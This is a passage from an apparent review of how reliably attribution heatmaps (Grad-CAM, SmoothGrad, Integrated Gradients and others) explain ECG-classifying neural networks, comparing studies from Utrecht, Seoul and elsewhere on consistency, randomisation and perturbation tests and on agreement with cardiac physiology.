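The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor heatmaps are hard to attribute to inaccurate models. Slow sinus rhythm was a partial exception. Its models averaged 0.64 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for uncommon conditions, compared with more than 0.85 for the other eight diagnoses. This is not surprising, since a median beat leaves out the gaps between beats.

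### Twelve methods on the same model

The simplest test gives one model and one ECG to several methods and compares the results. Arends and colleagues measured the similarity of two heatmaps, a and b, by their Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Here i runs over the points of the ECG, and ā and b̄ are the average scores. A correlation of 1 means the two heatmaps rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

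Methods with similar formulas tended to agree. Among those that use a baseline input, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepSHAP to 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a version of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad's added noise. Correlations between families of methods were all low, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps resembled those of almost no other method.

The methods measure different things, so low agreement does not show that any of the heatmaps is wrong. Arends and colleagues treat this experiment as a description of the methods, not as a test of their correctness. High agreement is also weak evidence that the heatmaps are right. If a developer reports that GradientSHAP confirms an Integrated Gradients result, the two methods probably agree because their calculations are nearly the same.

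The disagreement still matters in practice because people can't resolve it by looking at the heatmaps. Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the black box*, trained a network to detect infarction in emergency patients with chest pain and applied Grad-CAM, Saliency and a variant of SmoothGrad. All three methods highlighted clinically relevant regions of the ECG, but not the same ones. A developer who had tried only one method would have found its heatmap convincing and had no reason to try another.

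### Ten networks trained on the same ECGs

Arends and colleagues next compared heatmaps across the ten copies of each model, which learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the mean correlation between copies was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82 and Guided Grad-CAM the least at 0.29. Squaring these correlations shows that one copy's SmoothGrad heatmap accounts for about 67% of the variation in another's, compared with about 8% for Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM varied the most from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

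The correlation varied less by diagnosis than by method. Averaged over all methods, it ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy to 0.62 for first-degree AV block. Arends and colleagues were struck by the 0.57 for sinus rhythm, because they expected only a few segments of the ECG to matter for such a simple task.

They count this variation against the attribution methods, citing the implementation invariance axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, by which two functionally equivalent networks should receive the same heatmap. Their argument has a gap, because two networks are functionally equivalent only if they give equal outputs for *every possible* input, and the Utrecht copies merely had similarly high accuracy. Two networks can have the same AUROC and disagree about individual patients. Even two that agree on every real ECG may react differently to a slightly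 altered one, which is what a gradient measures. The axiom doesn't apply in these cases.

The copies may really have learned to use different features. Machine-learning researchers call it the Rashomon effect when many different models perform equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which models with nearly identical performance relied on different subsets of the input features. ECG leads carry overlapping information, so ECG networks have many opportunities to differ in this way. If the copies do use different features, a faithful method should give them different heatmaps.

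Some of the variation may come from the random numbers that SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and Shapley sampling use, which can lead them to produce different heatmaps for the same ECG and network. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how to separate the sources of variation by retraining the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then repeating only the explanation with the model fixed. One could also test whether the retrained networks themselves differ by deleting parts of the same ECGs, such as the P wave or QRS complex, and comparing how each network's output changes. If the outputs change in the same way but the heatmaps differ, the method is probably at fault.

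Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for anyone hoping to discover new signs of disease from heatmaps. A pattern in a heatmap may accurately show what one network uses and still disappear after retraining, so it isn't yet evidence about the disease.

### Networks with random weights

High consistency can also mean that a heatmap doesn't depend on the model. An edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image, doesn't use the model, so it would produce the same picture for all ten copies and score a perfect 1.

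In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used photographs and other images to test whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In their weight randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computed a new heatmap after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels. A heatmap that looks the same for the real network and for one of these others can't help anyone find faults in the real one.

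Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when the weights in every layer were randomized, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector.

Arends and colleagues repeated the weight randomisation test on one of their atrial fibrillation models. All twelve methods' heatmaps lost much of their resemblance to the originals within the first three steps, about as fast as the model's AUROC fell. Nine methods ended with a correlation near zero. The other three, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, declined more slowly and kept some correlation after the whole network was random.

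The results on photographs therefore did not hold for ECGs. Guided Grad-CAM failed on photographs but passed on ECGs, while the plain gradient did the reverse.

One possible reason is the treatment of negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues found that after randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input. The correlation with the original heatmaps stayed high when they ignored the sign of the scores, but dropped to zero almost at once when they kept it. Two networks can differ completely in whether a higher voltage at some point raises or lowers the output, and yet both be more sensitive around the QRS complex than in the flat stretches. Their unsigned heatmaps then look alike even though their signed heatmaps have nothing in common.

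Saliency discards the sign by definition, and so does SmoothGrad if the developers average Saliency scores instead of raw gradients. This could explain part of the correlation that these two methods kept after randomisation. It would also mean that Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input passed partly because their scores had signs. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It applied 13 methods to four ECG models and compared the unsigned scores with the size of the voltages at the same points. The mean rank correlation was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.57 for Gradient times Input and only 0.07 for the plain gradient. The unsigned heatmap from Integrated Gradients therefore largely reproduces the ECG itself, and much of it would probably survive randomisation. A developer who chooses Integrated Gradients because it passed the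 test and then draws absolute values may be discarding the signs that helped it pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the test. If a photograph contains a single object, an untrained network may respond most strongly to that object, and a well-trained one should too. The two heatmaps then agree because both are right. To avoid this coincidence, they designed tasks in which the correct answer was not the most obvious thing in the picture. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both it and plain gradients passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when applied carefully, may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods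 from bad ones.

In an ECG of bundle branch block, the QRS complex is both the tallest wave and the part a heatmap should highlight. Atrial fibrillation is a better choice for the test because its main sign in a median beat is a missing P wave, which a random network has no reason to respond to. This makes the result harder to excuse, although nobody knows whether the Utrecht model relied on the missing P wave. The test also covered only one model and one diagnosis, which is limited evidence for judging three methods.

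### Deleting the points that the heatmap ranks highest

Perturbation tests are the most direct of the four because they measure the model's predictions. In a deletion test, the computer replaces the highest-ranked points of the ECG in steps and records the model's output F(k) after each step k. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting from a blank signal and restoring the highest-ranked points first. One common summary of deletion is the average fall over all K steps:

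A = (1/K) Σ [F(0) − F(k)]

Deleting any points may lower the output, so A means little by itself. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a study of brain-wave models, subtracts the value of A obtained by deleting points in random order from the heatmap's A. The difference is the benefit of using the heatmap.

Arends and colleagues replaced 1% of the points at a time until they had altered 30% of each ECG. They filled each gap by interpolating between neighbouring points and adding a little random noise. The filling method matters because a crude replacement can still reveal the diagnosis. For example, if a heatmap for bundle branch block always marks the QRS, replacing the marked points with zeros leaves a flat stretch whose length still shows how wide the QRS was.

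After 30% perturbation, the AUROC was about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which is no better than guessing. It was about 0.65 for Saliency, Gradient times Input and DeepSHAP, and about 0.75 for most of the others. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the model evidently did not depend much on the points that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

SmoothGrad therefore did best on two tests, consistency across copies and perturbation, but was one of three methods to fall short on weight randomisation. Two components in its heatmap could explain these results. One would come from the shape of the ECG, which doesn't depend on the weights, so it would survive randomisation and make different copies look alike. The other would come from what the network learned and would explain why deleting the points did so much damage. The first component is probably not simple wave height, since Gumpfer and colleagues found a correlation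 of only 0.02 between SmoothGrad scores and voltage, but it may be steepness. The experiments don't show how much each component contributes, but a researcher could estimate this by subtracting the average heatmap of many random networks and repeating the consistency and perturbation tests.

SmoothGrad may also have had an advantage in the perturbation test. It scores each point by how much a tiny change in voltage there affects the model's output, averaged over noisy copies of the ECG. The test changed the voltage at the highest-scoring points and introduced noise there, so a method that predicts sensitivity to noise should outperform others. That result wouldn't show whether SmoothGrad also identifies the features that lead the model to a diagnosis on a clean ECG.

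Arends and colleagues did not retrain their models on the altered ECGs, so the networks had to classify signals unlike any in their training data. A fall in AUROC might mean that the model had lost evidence it needed, or only that it handles unfamiliar inputs badly. Gumpfer and colleagues excluded perturbation-based explanation methods from their comparison because of such distortions. The noise in the Utrecht experiment had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the unit is millivolts, that is two and a half times the ST elevation that doctors look for in an infarction. If a heatmap's top points were scattered over all eight leads, this noise would affect every wave, whereas with a compact heatmap it would affect only one stretch. Adding the same noise at random points would have been a useful comparison, but Arends and colleagues compared the twelve methods only with one another.

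Deletion is also a poor test when the sign is the absence of something. Suppose a heatmap correctly marks where the P wave should be in atrial fibrillation. Interpolating across that stretch still leaves no P wave, so apart from the effect of the noise, the model's prediction should not change, and the heatmap would score badly even if it were perfectly faithful.

Two heatmaps can perform equally well when tested and still suggest different explanations of a model's decision. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports this for a model that plans delivery routes. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT emphasised different kinds of features, but altering each method's top-ranked item changed the model's decision almost equally often, with rates within two percentage points of each other.

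### Grad-CAM: last in Utrecht, first in Seoul

Suh and colleagues, at Seoul National University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. Their network classified eight-second, single-lead recordings as containing either only normal beats or at least one premature atrial or ventricular beat. The dataset, Icentia11K, has a label for every beat, so they knew which beats were abnormal. They tested eleven methods on about 3,270 recordings that the network had classified correctly with over 90% probability.

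They used three measures. For the localisation score, they counted the number of points n in the abnormal beats, took the n highest-scoring points of the heatmap and divided the overlap of the two sets by their union. For the pointing game, they checked only whether the single highest point fell in an abnormal beat. The degradation score is a perturbation test in two directions:

D = ∫₀¹ [L(s) − M(s)] ds

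M(s) is the model's probability for the correct class after the computer replaces a fraction s of the recording, starting with the points the heatmap ranks highest. L(s) is the same probability when the computer starts with the lowest-ranked points. Suh and colleagues rescaled both curves to run from 1 to 0, so a useless ranking gives a D of about 0 and a very good one approaches 1.

| Method | Localisation score | Pointing game | Degradation score |
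|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.885 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.879 |
| Saliency | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.346 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.237 |
| Random scores | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the most appropriate method for ECGs, well ahead of Integrated Gradients. But Grad-CAM's lead comes almost entirely from the localisation score. On the degradation score, the only one of the three scores that uses the model's output, Grad-CAM and four other methods are nearly tied.

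The localisation score favours methods that colour a whole beat. The pointing-game result shows that Integrated Gradients usually found an abnormal beat, but it presumably concentrated its colour on a few points within that beat. If the network used only those points, this heatmap was more faithful than one that coloured the whole beat. A score based on labels can't show this, because it measures how well a heatmap matches the parts of the ECG a person would want the model to use.

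In the paper's table, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures. Two different calculations are very unlikely to match that closely over thousands of recordings, so Guided Backpropagation may not have run as intended.

The Seoul and Utrecht results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of Grad-CAM. Finding one odd beat in eight seconds requires only coarse timing, and with a single lead it doesn't matter that Grad-CAM gives all leads the same curve. Explaining a median beat with eight leads requires identifying a wave and a lead, and Grad-CAM is bad at both. The Utrecht network was also so deep that one step near its end would cover about two seconds, which is longer than the whole beat.

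The studies also perturbed the ECGs differently. In Seoul, Suh and colleagues replaced 64 ms windows with their average voltage, which suits a smooth heatmap. In Utrecht, Arends and colleagues replaced individual points, which suits a speckled one. This may be why Saliency did badly in the first study and well in the second. The outcome measures are not interchangeable either. If deletion halved every patient's predicted probability, a test based on probability would show a large effect, but AUROC would not change because it depends only on how the model ranks the patients.

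The Seoul group published a larger evaluation in 2024. Citing it among other works, Arends and colleagues write that the methods' performance depends heavily on the task and that there is no agreed way to choose between them. They also mention that Goettling and colleagues, who developed the xECGArch network, found that Grad-CAM-type methods often did poorly in perturbation tests.

### A favourable result and a mixed one

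Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, report much more favourable results. Their network sorts single heartbeats from one lead into five classes with 98.51% accuracy. When they removed the 20% of points that the heatmap ranked highest, the model's confidence fell by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random points. Inserting only the top 30% restored 91.3% of the original confidence. After they randomised the network's weights, the new heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the originals.

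The comparison with random deletion is a strength, but random deletion is easy to beat. Each heartbeat has 187 samples, so the top 20% is about 37 samples, or roughly 100 ms, which is about the length of a QRS complex. Any ranking that puts the QRS first would delete the most prominent wave in one piece, whereas random deletion spreads the deleted samples over the whole beat. A ranking by voltage alone, which needs no model, might put the QRS first quite well. To show that the heatmap contains information about the network, Fatima and colleagues would need to show that it beats the voltage ranking too.

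The field has no agreed threshold for passing a randomisation test. Fatima and colleagues interpret their correlation of 0.18 as strong dependence on the learned weights, whereas Arends and colleagues expected the correlation to reach zero and criticised three methods because it did not.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this paper. Fatima and colleagues used both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but report one set of results without saying which method produced it. The score for detecting fusion beats is 0.70 in one table and 0.77 in another. The discussion also contains a leftover remark about making the text compact while "still looking like a high-quality journal discussion section". The results may well be right, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

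Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, chose a task in which the answer is easier to check. Their network predicted ECG intervals and amplitudes, so they knew in advance which part of the tracing was relevant. They compared nine explanation methods in a perturbation test and also asked medical experts to judge the heatmaps. Some methods were clearly inferior, but which one was best depended on the measurement. The experts' judgments often differed from the perturbation test results. Storås and colleagues recommend trying several methods to find the most suitable one.

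### Choosing a method for a given task

Developers who try several methods need a rule for choosing among them, or they will keep the heatmap that looks best. The existing tests support a few narrow choices. There is direct evidence for using Grad-CAM to find premature beats in a long single-lead recording, but it is a poor choice for showing which wave or lead matters in a twelve-lead ECG, at least when it uses a deep layer. SmoothGrad is a reasonable candidate for showing which voltages the output is sensitive to, provided that developers also show what it produces for a network with random weights. DeepSHAP and Gradient times Input were the only methods tested in Utrecht that both lost their correlation under randomisation and brought the AUROC down to 0.65 or less. However, their scores partly depend on the height of the waves, so they may miss a flat segment.

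Even these choices may not apply to other models. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the Utrecht study used data from one centre and one type of network, with no external validation. Arends and colleagues also adjusted the methods' parameters until the heatmaps stopped visibly changing. Bhardwaj and colleagues ask whether the instability comes only from the attribution methods or partly from this dataset and architecture, and they would like to see the same tests on transformers. Developers already use heatmaps with transformers. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes applying LIME to one, along with a version of Grad-CAM adapted to its final attention block.

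Another limitation is that the test set's 1,351 ECGs came from only 250 patients, and recordings from the same person resemble one another. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) found that the uncertainty in its faithfulness results grew materially when the analysis resampled participants instead of individual beats. The gap between 0.50 and 0.92 in Utrecht would probably still be clear after such a correction, but the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 might not be.

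Developers can rely less on other people's results by testing methods on their own task. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* describes such checks of Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM for a condition in which an extra pathway activates the ventricles early. A more demanding option is to train the same type of network on a task with a known answer, such as predicting the height of the R peak in V1, and see which methods point to that peak. Wagner and colleagues compared four methods on amplitude tasks, and according to Gumpfer and colleagues, the plain gradient was the most reliable. The test task should resemble the real one as closely as possible, because Storås and colleagues found that a method can do well on one measurement and badly on another. For an AV block model, the test network could predict the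 PR interval. For a model that predicts a low ejection fraction, nobody knows which measurement would be the right substitute, so no attribution method can yet be recommended for that task based on its results on other tasks.

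## Do the highlighted waves match known heart physiology?

For conditions with well-known ECG signs, heatmaps averaged over many patients mostly highlight the waves that a cardiologist would check. On individual ECGs, the heatmaps overlap modestly with experts' markings. Models can also predict a patient's sex from an ECG, which cardiologists can't do, and two studies that used the same type of heatmap disagreed on whether it showed anything consistent for this prediction. Even when a heatmap closely matches known physiology, it doesn't show what the model measured in the highlighted wave.

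### Four conditions with textbook signs

In the QRS complex, the Q wave is a downward deflection at the start, the R wave is the upward spike, and the S wave is the dip after it. A complex with no upward part is called a QS complex.

Wagner and colleagues compared heatmaps with textbook criteria for four conditions: left ventricular hypertrophy, complete left bundle branch block, and old infarctions of the front (anterior) and lower (inferior) walls of the heart. They trained two convolutional networks, the shallow LeNet and the much deeper XResNet, on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients.

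For each condition, they took the 100 ECGs to which the network gave the highest probability and averaged their Saliency heatmaps. To get one number for each part of the heartbeat, they used a separate network, trained only to label the parts of an ECG. It gives the probability s(m, t) that moment t belongs to part m, which can be a whole wave or a single point such as the R peak. The score of part m in one lead is

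score(m) = Σ a(t) · s(m, t) / Σ s(m, t)

where a(t) is the heatmap's score at moment t and both sums run over time. The division turns the total into an average, so a T wave doesn't gain from being long. Probabilities also work better here than hard boundaries, which sometimes lose very short parts altogether.

| Condition | Textbook sign | Parts with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | Tall R wave in V5 with a deep S wave in V1 | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6; ST segment in V1 |
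| Complete left bundle branch block | QRS of at least 120 ms, mostly downward in V1 | R peak in V1, then the late P wave, PQ segment and early ST segment in V1 |
| Old inferior infarction | Long, deep Q waves in II, III and aVF | Q peak and first half of the Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III |
| Old anterior infarction | QS complexes in V1 to V3 | R peak and start of the QRS in V1 and V2 |

The two networks gave similar results, with small differences in ranking. The match is closest for inferior infarction, where the heatmaps highlighted the expected wave in all three textbook leads. They also highlighted aVL, but this lead is half the difference between leads I and III, so it partly repeats information in the other leads. For anterior infarction, the heatmaps highlighted the R peak even though a QS complex has no R wave, probably because the networks were responding to its absence. Saliency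 can show a missing wave because it doesn't multiply the gradient by the voltage.

The other two matches are looser. The usual hypertrophy rule includes the depth of the S wave in V1, but the heatmaps highlighted the R peak there and gave little weight to S waves. The defining sign of bundle branch block is the width of the QRS complex. Width isn't a property of any single point, so colour in V1 can't show whether the network measured it.

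Wagner and colleagues therefore added Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that tests for a named feature. For a wide QRS, they collected ECGs with a QRS longer than 120 ms and random ECGs without one. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the values in one of the network's hidden layers. This classifier defines a direction in the layer that corresponds to "wider QRS". They then checked whether a small step in that direction raised the network's score for left bundle branch block. They repeated this with ten classifiers in each of ten retrained networks, and ignored any layer where the classifier was less than 70% accurate.

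Both architectures consistently used a wide QRS for bundle branch block, the Sokolow-Lyon criterion for hypertrophy and abnormal Q waves for infarction. This is better evidence than heatmap colour because it concerns a specific feature. It doesn't prove that the networks measure QRS duration, because ECGs with a wide QRS also differ from others in shape, and the linear classifier may have detected that instead.

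The averages also come from the clearest cases, so they don't show whether the networks relied on the same waves in borderline patients, for whom a doctor would most want an explanation.

### Comparing heatmaps with experts' markings

Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, measured agreement on individual ECGs. Their network classified ECGs as normal or abnormal with 83% accuracy, using 400 ms that included the QRS complex and T wave. Two experts, who saw neither the recorded diagnosis nor the network's prediction, marked the important segments of 20 other ECGs, half of them normal. The main measure of agreement was the Dice coefficient:

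Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the set of points the expert marked, and B is the set of points where the heatmap's score exceeds a threshold. Identical sets give 1 and sets with no overlap give 0.

Integrated Gradients did best, with a mean Dice of 0.47, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the experts' markings. LIME and Kernel SHAP had rank correlations of about 0 and still got a Dice of 0.42, so a heatmap can reach that Dice without any real agreement with the experts about which points matter. For example, if the experts marked about 27% of the window, a heatmap that coloured everything would also get a Dice of 0.42.

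Even 0.47 is probably too high. Dobiczek and colleagues chose the threshold, the attribution method and the processing of the scores to maximise Dice on the same 20 cases. They also scored only the leads that an expert had marked, so colour in an irrelevant lead did not lower the score.

The study mainly aimed to improve on these heatmaps with CineECG, which converts the twelve leads into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. Dobiczek and colleagues added up the scores of all leads at each moment and coloured the path accordingly. Dice rose to 0.56 and the rank correlation to 0.22. They conclude that the projection filters out unstable scores. However, the projection also makes the task easier, because the heatmap has to match the experts only in time, not in the choice of lead. The experts had also marked the three-dimensional path separately, so the two Dice values were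 calculated against different expert markings.

The overlap on the CineECG path was no worse when the network's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this to mean that the heatmap finds the abnormality even when the classification is wrong, which would make it useful for debugging. A more worrying possibility is that the heatmap highlights the same prominent parts of the ECG whatever the network predicts, which would make it useless for catching errors. Twenty cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

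### Which wave differs between men and women?

Cardiologists can't reliably tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so they have no textbook sign to compare with a heatmap. Hicks and colleagues, in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network to predict sex using median beats from a Danish population study of 8,939 people. In a second Danish study of 6,667 people, it was correct 89% of the time. They computed a version of Grad-CAM for each lead and averaged the results. The strongest colour was on the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave.

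They then checked this finding in two ways. First, they replaced one wave at a time with a straight line. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.5% without the P wave, to 79.8% without the T wave and to 62.4% without the QRS complex. Guessing "female" every time would have been right 51% of the time. Second, they gave a simple logistic regression the duration of the QRS complex and the heights and timing of its R and S waves, which together contain information about the slope. The regression reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% using QRS duration alone.

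These checks give good support to the QRS complex as a whole, but much less to the downslope. The first check removed the entire complex, so it could not isolate the downslope. In the second, the extra measurements closed only 4 points of the 20-percentage-point gap between QRS duration alone and the network. Hicks and colleagues suggest that the downslope is probably not the only source of information, or that its relation to sex is too complex for logistic regression.

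Storås, Andersen and colleagues explored this further in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023). Hicks and several of his co-authors also worked on the new study, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. This time the network took full ten-second recordings and was 74% accurate on the test set. The team made 919 Grad-CAM heatmaps of correctly classified ECGs.

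Two practising physicians, with experience in general practice, internal medicine and endocrinology, discussed heatmaps in interviews. They also independently reviewed 15 heatmaps from the normal ECGs that the network had classified with the greatest certainty, without knowing the patients' sex. Neither could find a feature that the colour consistently marked. They had expected red on the same part of every QRS complex, but most heatmaps lacked that pattern. They suspected that poor recordings partly explained the inconsistency, and they asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the dataset. By the end, they had less confidence in the network. Both thought the approach was not useful for finding new differences between men's and women's ECGs.

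The two studies differed in almost every respect that could affect a heatmap:

| | Hicks and colleagues | Storås and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Median beat | Ten seconds |
| Network | Trained for this task from the start | Adapted from a network that told real ECGs from computer-generated ones |
| ECGs used for training | About 7,150 in each run | 5,000, after the earlier training |
| Source of the ECGs | Danish population studies | PTB-XL, recorded from 1989 to 1996 |
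| Accuracy on separate data | 89% | 74% |
| Judges of the heatmaps | The research team | Two physicians unaware of the patients' sex |

The input is probably the most important difference. A median beat contains only one QRS complex, always in nearly the same place, so a consistent pattern is easy to see. In a ten-second recording, the network can draw on different beats in different patients. Storås and colleagues offer this explanation and recommend trying median beats. Grad-CAM's low time resolution makes the problem worse. The last convolutional layer had only five values for the whole recording, or about one every two seconds, so Storås and colleagues used the layer before it.

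The lower accuracy may also have contributed, since a weaker network may rely on less consistent features. Other networks have exceeded 84% on the same task and dataset, so the recordings contain enough information for higher accuracy. Storås and colleagues mostly blame the heatmap method rather than the network, but they used only one of each, so they couldn't tell which was responsible.

About 93% of their heatmaps for women were almost entirely dark blue, meaning low importance, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians suggested that the network had learned signs of being male and classified everyone else as female. That is possible, but the difference may also come from the calculation, because Grad-CAM discards negative values. If the network had one output that rose for men, and the heatmaps explained that output, evidence for "female" would be negative and would not appear.

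A simple next step would be to align the existing heatmaps at each R peak and average them, as Wagner and colleagues did. If the downslope stood out in the average, the physicians would have been looking at a real pattern hidden by noise.

### The ageing heart and thickened heart muscle

Networks can also estimate a person's age from an ECG. Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk*, applied a network trained on more than 1.5 million Brazilian patients to participants in a German population study. The estimates were wrong by about eight years on average. People whose estimated age was more than eight years too high died at a 41% higher rate than those with accurate estimates, after adjustment for age and sex.

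To find out why, Hempel and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for every recording, cut the results into single beats and averaged them. Among the chest leads, V1 and V4 contributed most. In V1, the P wave raised the estimated age, the 30 ms on either side of the R peak lowered it, and the next 60 ms raised it. In V4, the R peak and T wave raised the estimate, while the P wave had little influence.

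Hempel and colleagues conclude that the network uses ECG features known to reflect ageing. This match is not very informative, because ageing affects most of the heartbeat and the heatmaps highlighted most of it. The durations of the P wave and QRS complex, the PR interval and the QT interval (from the start of the QRS to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate) all differed significantly between people whose age estimates were too high, accurate or too low. However, the groups overlapped too much for these four measurements to account for the predictions, so the network may be using the waves in ways that these measurements don't capture.

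*Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* (Berger, Preuer and colleagues, 2026) used plain gradients to explain a transformer trained on 11 public datasets. Averaged over all leads, the scores were highest for the PQ segment (0.133) and the P wave (0.127), followed by the QRS complex (0.081), ST segment (0.070) and T wave (0.063). In lead V1, the P wave scored 0.230. The pattern was similar in all 11 datasets.

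The two studies therefore agree about the P wave in V1 but disagree about the T wave. Their attribution methods could explain the disagreement. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline, which often favours tall waves, and plain gradients omit this step. The agreement is more interesting because the P wave is small, so Integrated Gradients has no obvious tendency to favour it. The P wave's importance is also physiologically plausible, since atrial activity produces it and the atria change with age.

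Berger and colleagues warn that their heatmaps don't establish causes, and they call for tests that remove or alter parts of the ECG. They also excluded 17.6% of recordings from this analysis, mostly because software couldn't mark the waves reliably or gave implausible measurements. Rhythm and conduction disorders were more common in the excluded group. The P wave finding therefore applies mainly to people with a clear P wave, and gives little information about how the network estimates age in people with atrial fibrillation.

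Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, often changes the ECG, but no single change identifies it. Shaulian and colleagues report that a network detected it with an AUROC of 0.96 and that heatmaps mainly highlighted the ST segment and T wave, though they don't say how much of the colour fell there. The match is plausible because changes in these parts are common in the disease. But they are also common when high blood pressure has thickened the muscle, and the heatmap doesn't show how the network would tell the two apart. Ayano and colleagues list an occlusion study of another inherited heart muscle disease, caused by a fault in the gene for the protein phospholamban. A cardiologist checked the highlighted regions in that study and found them comparable with expert knowledge.

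### What a match leaves open

Colour on the T wave doesn't show whether the network used the wave's height, shape or timing, and each of these can indicate different conditions. For example, a tall, narrow T wave can be a sign of high potassium, while one that ends late means a long QT interval, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. A cardiologist who sees the colour will naturally think of whichever sign fits the prediction, but the heatmap would look equally convincing if the network had used another.

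Heatmaps may also highlight the QRS complex simply because its waves are tall and steep, whatever the network predicts. Wagner and colleagues tested this with their amplitude tasks, in which networks predict the height of the P wave, R wave or T wave in each lead. They compared the four attribution methods in six experiments, one for each combination of the three waves and two architectures.

Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation gave the R peak the largest share of the score even for P-wave and T-wave height, and Grad-CAM behaved similarly. Only Saliency gave the correct wave the highest score in all six experiments, so the researchers used it for the four conditions described above. The paper isn't entirely consistent here, since a figure caption says all four methods favoured the QRS.

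The R peak might help a network find the other waves. Hicks and colleagues' results suggest that it helps only a little, at least in their network for estimating T-wave height. That network's average error rose from 5.8 to 8.7 microvolts when they removed the QRS complex, but to 339 microvolts when they removed the T wave. If Wagner and colleagues' networks behaved similarly, the attribution methods exaggerated the R peak's importance.

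Highlighting outside the QRS complex is therefore somewhat better evidence. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that classifies the mechanism of atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the atria. Its heatmaps highlighted the atrial activity and not the much taller QRS complex, as they should. The paper concludes that this gives greater confidence that the model could be used clinically. The result makes one kind of error less likely, but it doesn't show that the network uses the atrial activity correctly or that it would work at another hospital. The paper says other centres still need to confirm the network's performance.

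Readers also need to know how the developers chose the examples. Wagner and colleagues observe that most published heatmap findings rest on a few hand-picked ECGs. *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury* is unusually open about its selection. Its heatmaps come from three patients with injury and one without. After looking at each heatmap, the researchers selected the most active 4.1 seconds from four leads. They also scaled each heatmap separately, so the colours don't show which patient had the highest scores. These choices are reasonable for an illustration, but examples chosen this way can't show how often a heatmap matches physiology.

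A "representative" example can also score above average. Dobiczek and colleagues illustrate their results with a case of left anterior fascicular block, in which one branch of the left bundle fails. Its Dice score was 0.71, against an average of 0.47. Even in this case, the attribution scores faded on the T wave and fell almost to zero where the tracing crossed the zero line. They blame vanishing gradients, but Integrated Gradients with a flat baseline would also produce near-zero scores at the crossing because it multiplies by the voltage.

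### When the colour is in an unexpected place

A mismatch has at least four possible explanations, and a different check is useful for each.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap is wrong | Remove or alter the highlighted wave in every beat | The prediction hardly changes |
| The model relies on a shortcut feature | Test the model at other hospitals and on other ECG machines | Accuracy falls sharply |
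| The diagnosis in the dataset is wrong | Ask cardiologists to reread the ECGs without seeing the label | They disagree with the label |
| The heatmap shows a new sign | Measure the feature directly in new patients | It predicts the condition without the network |

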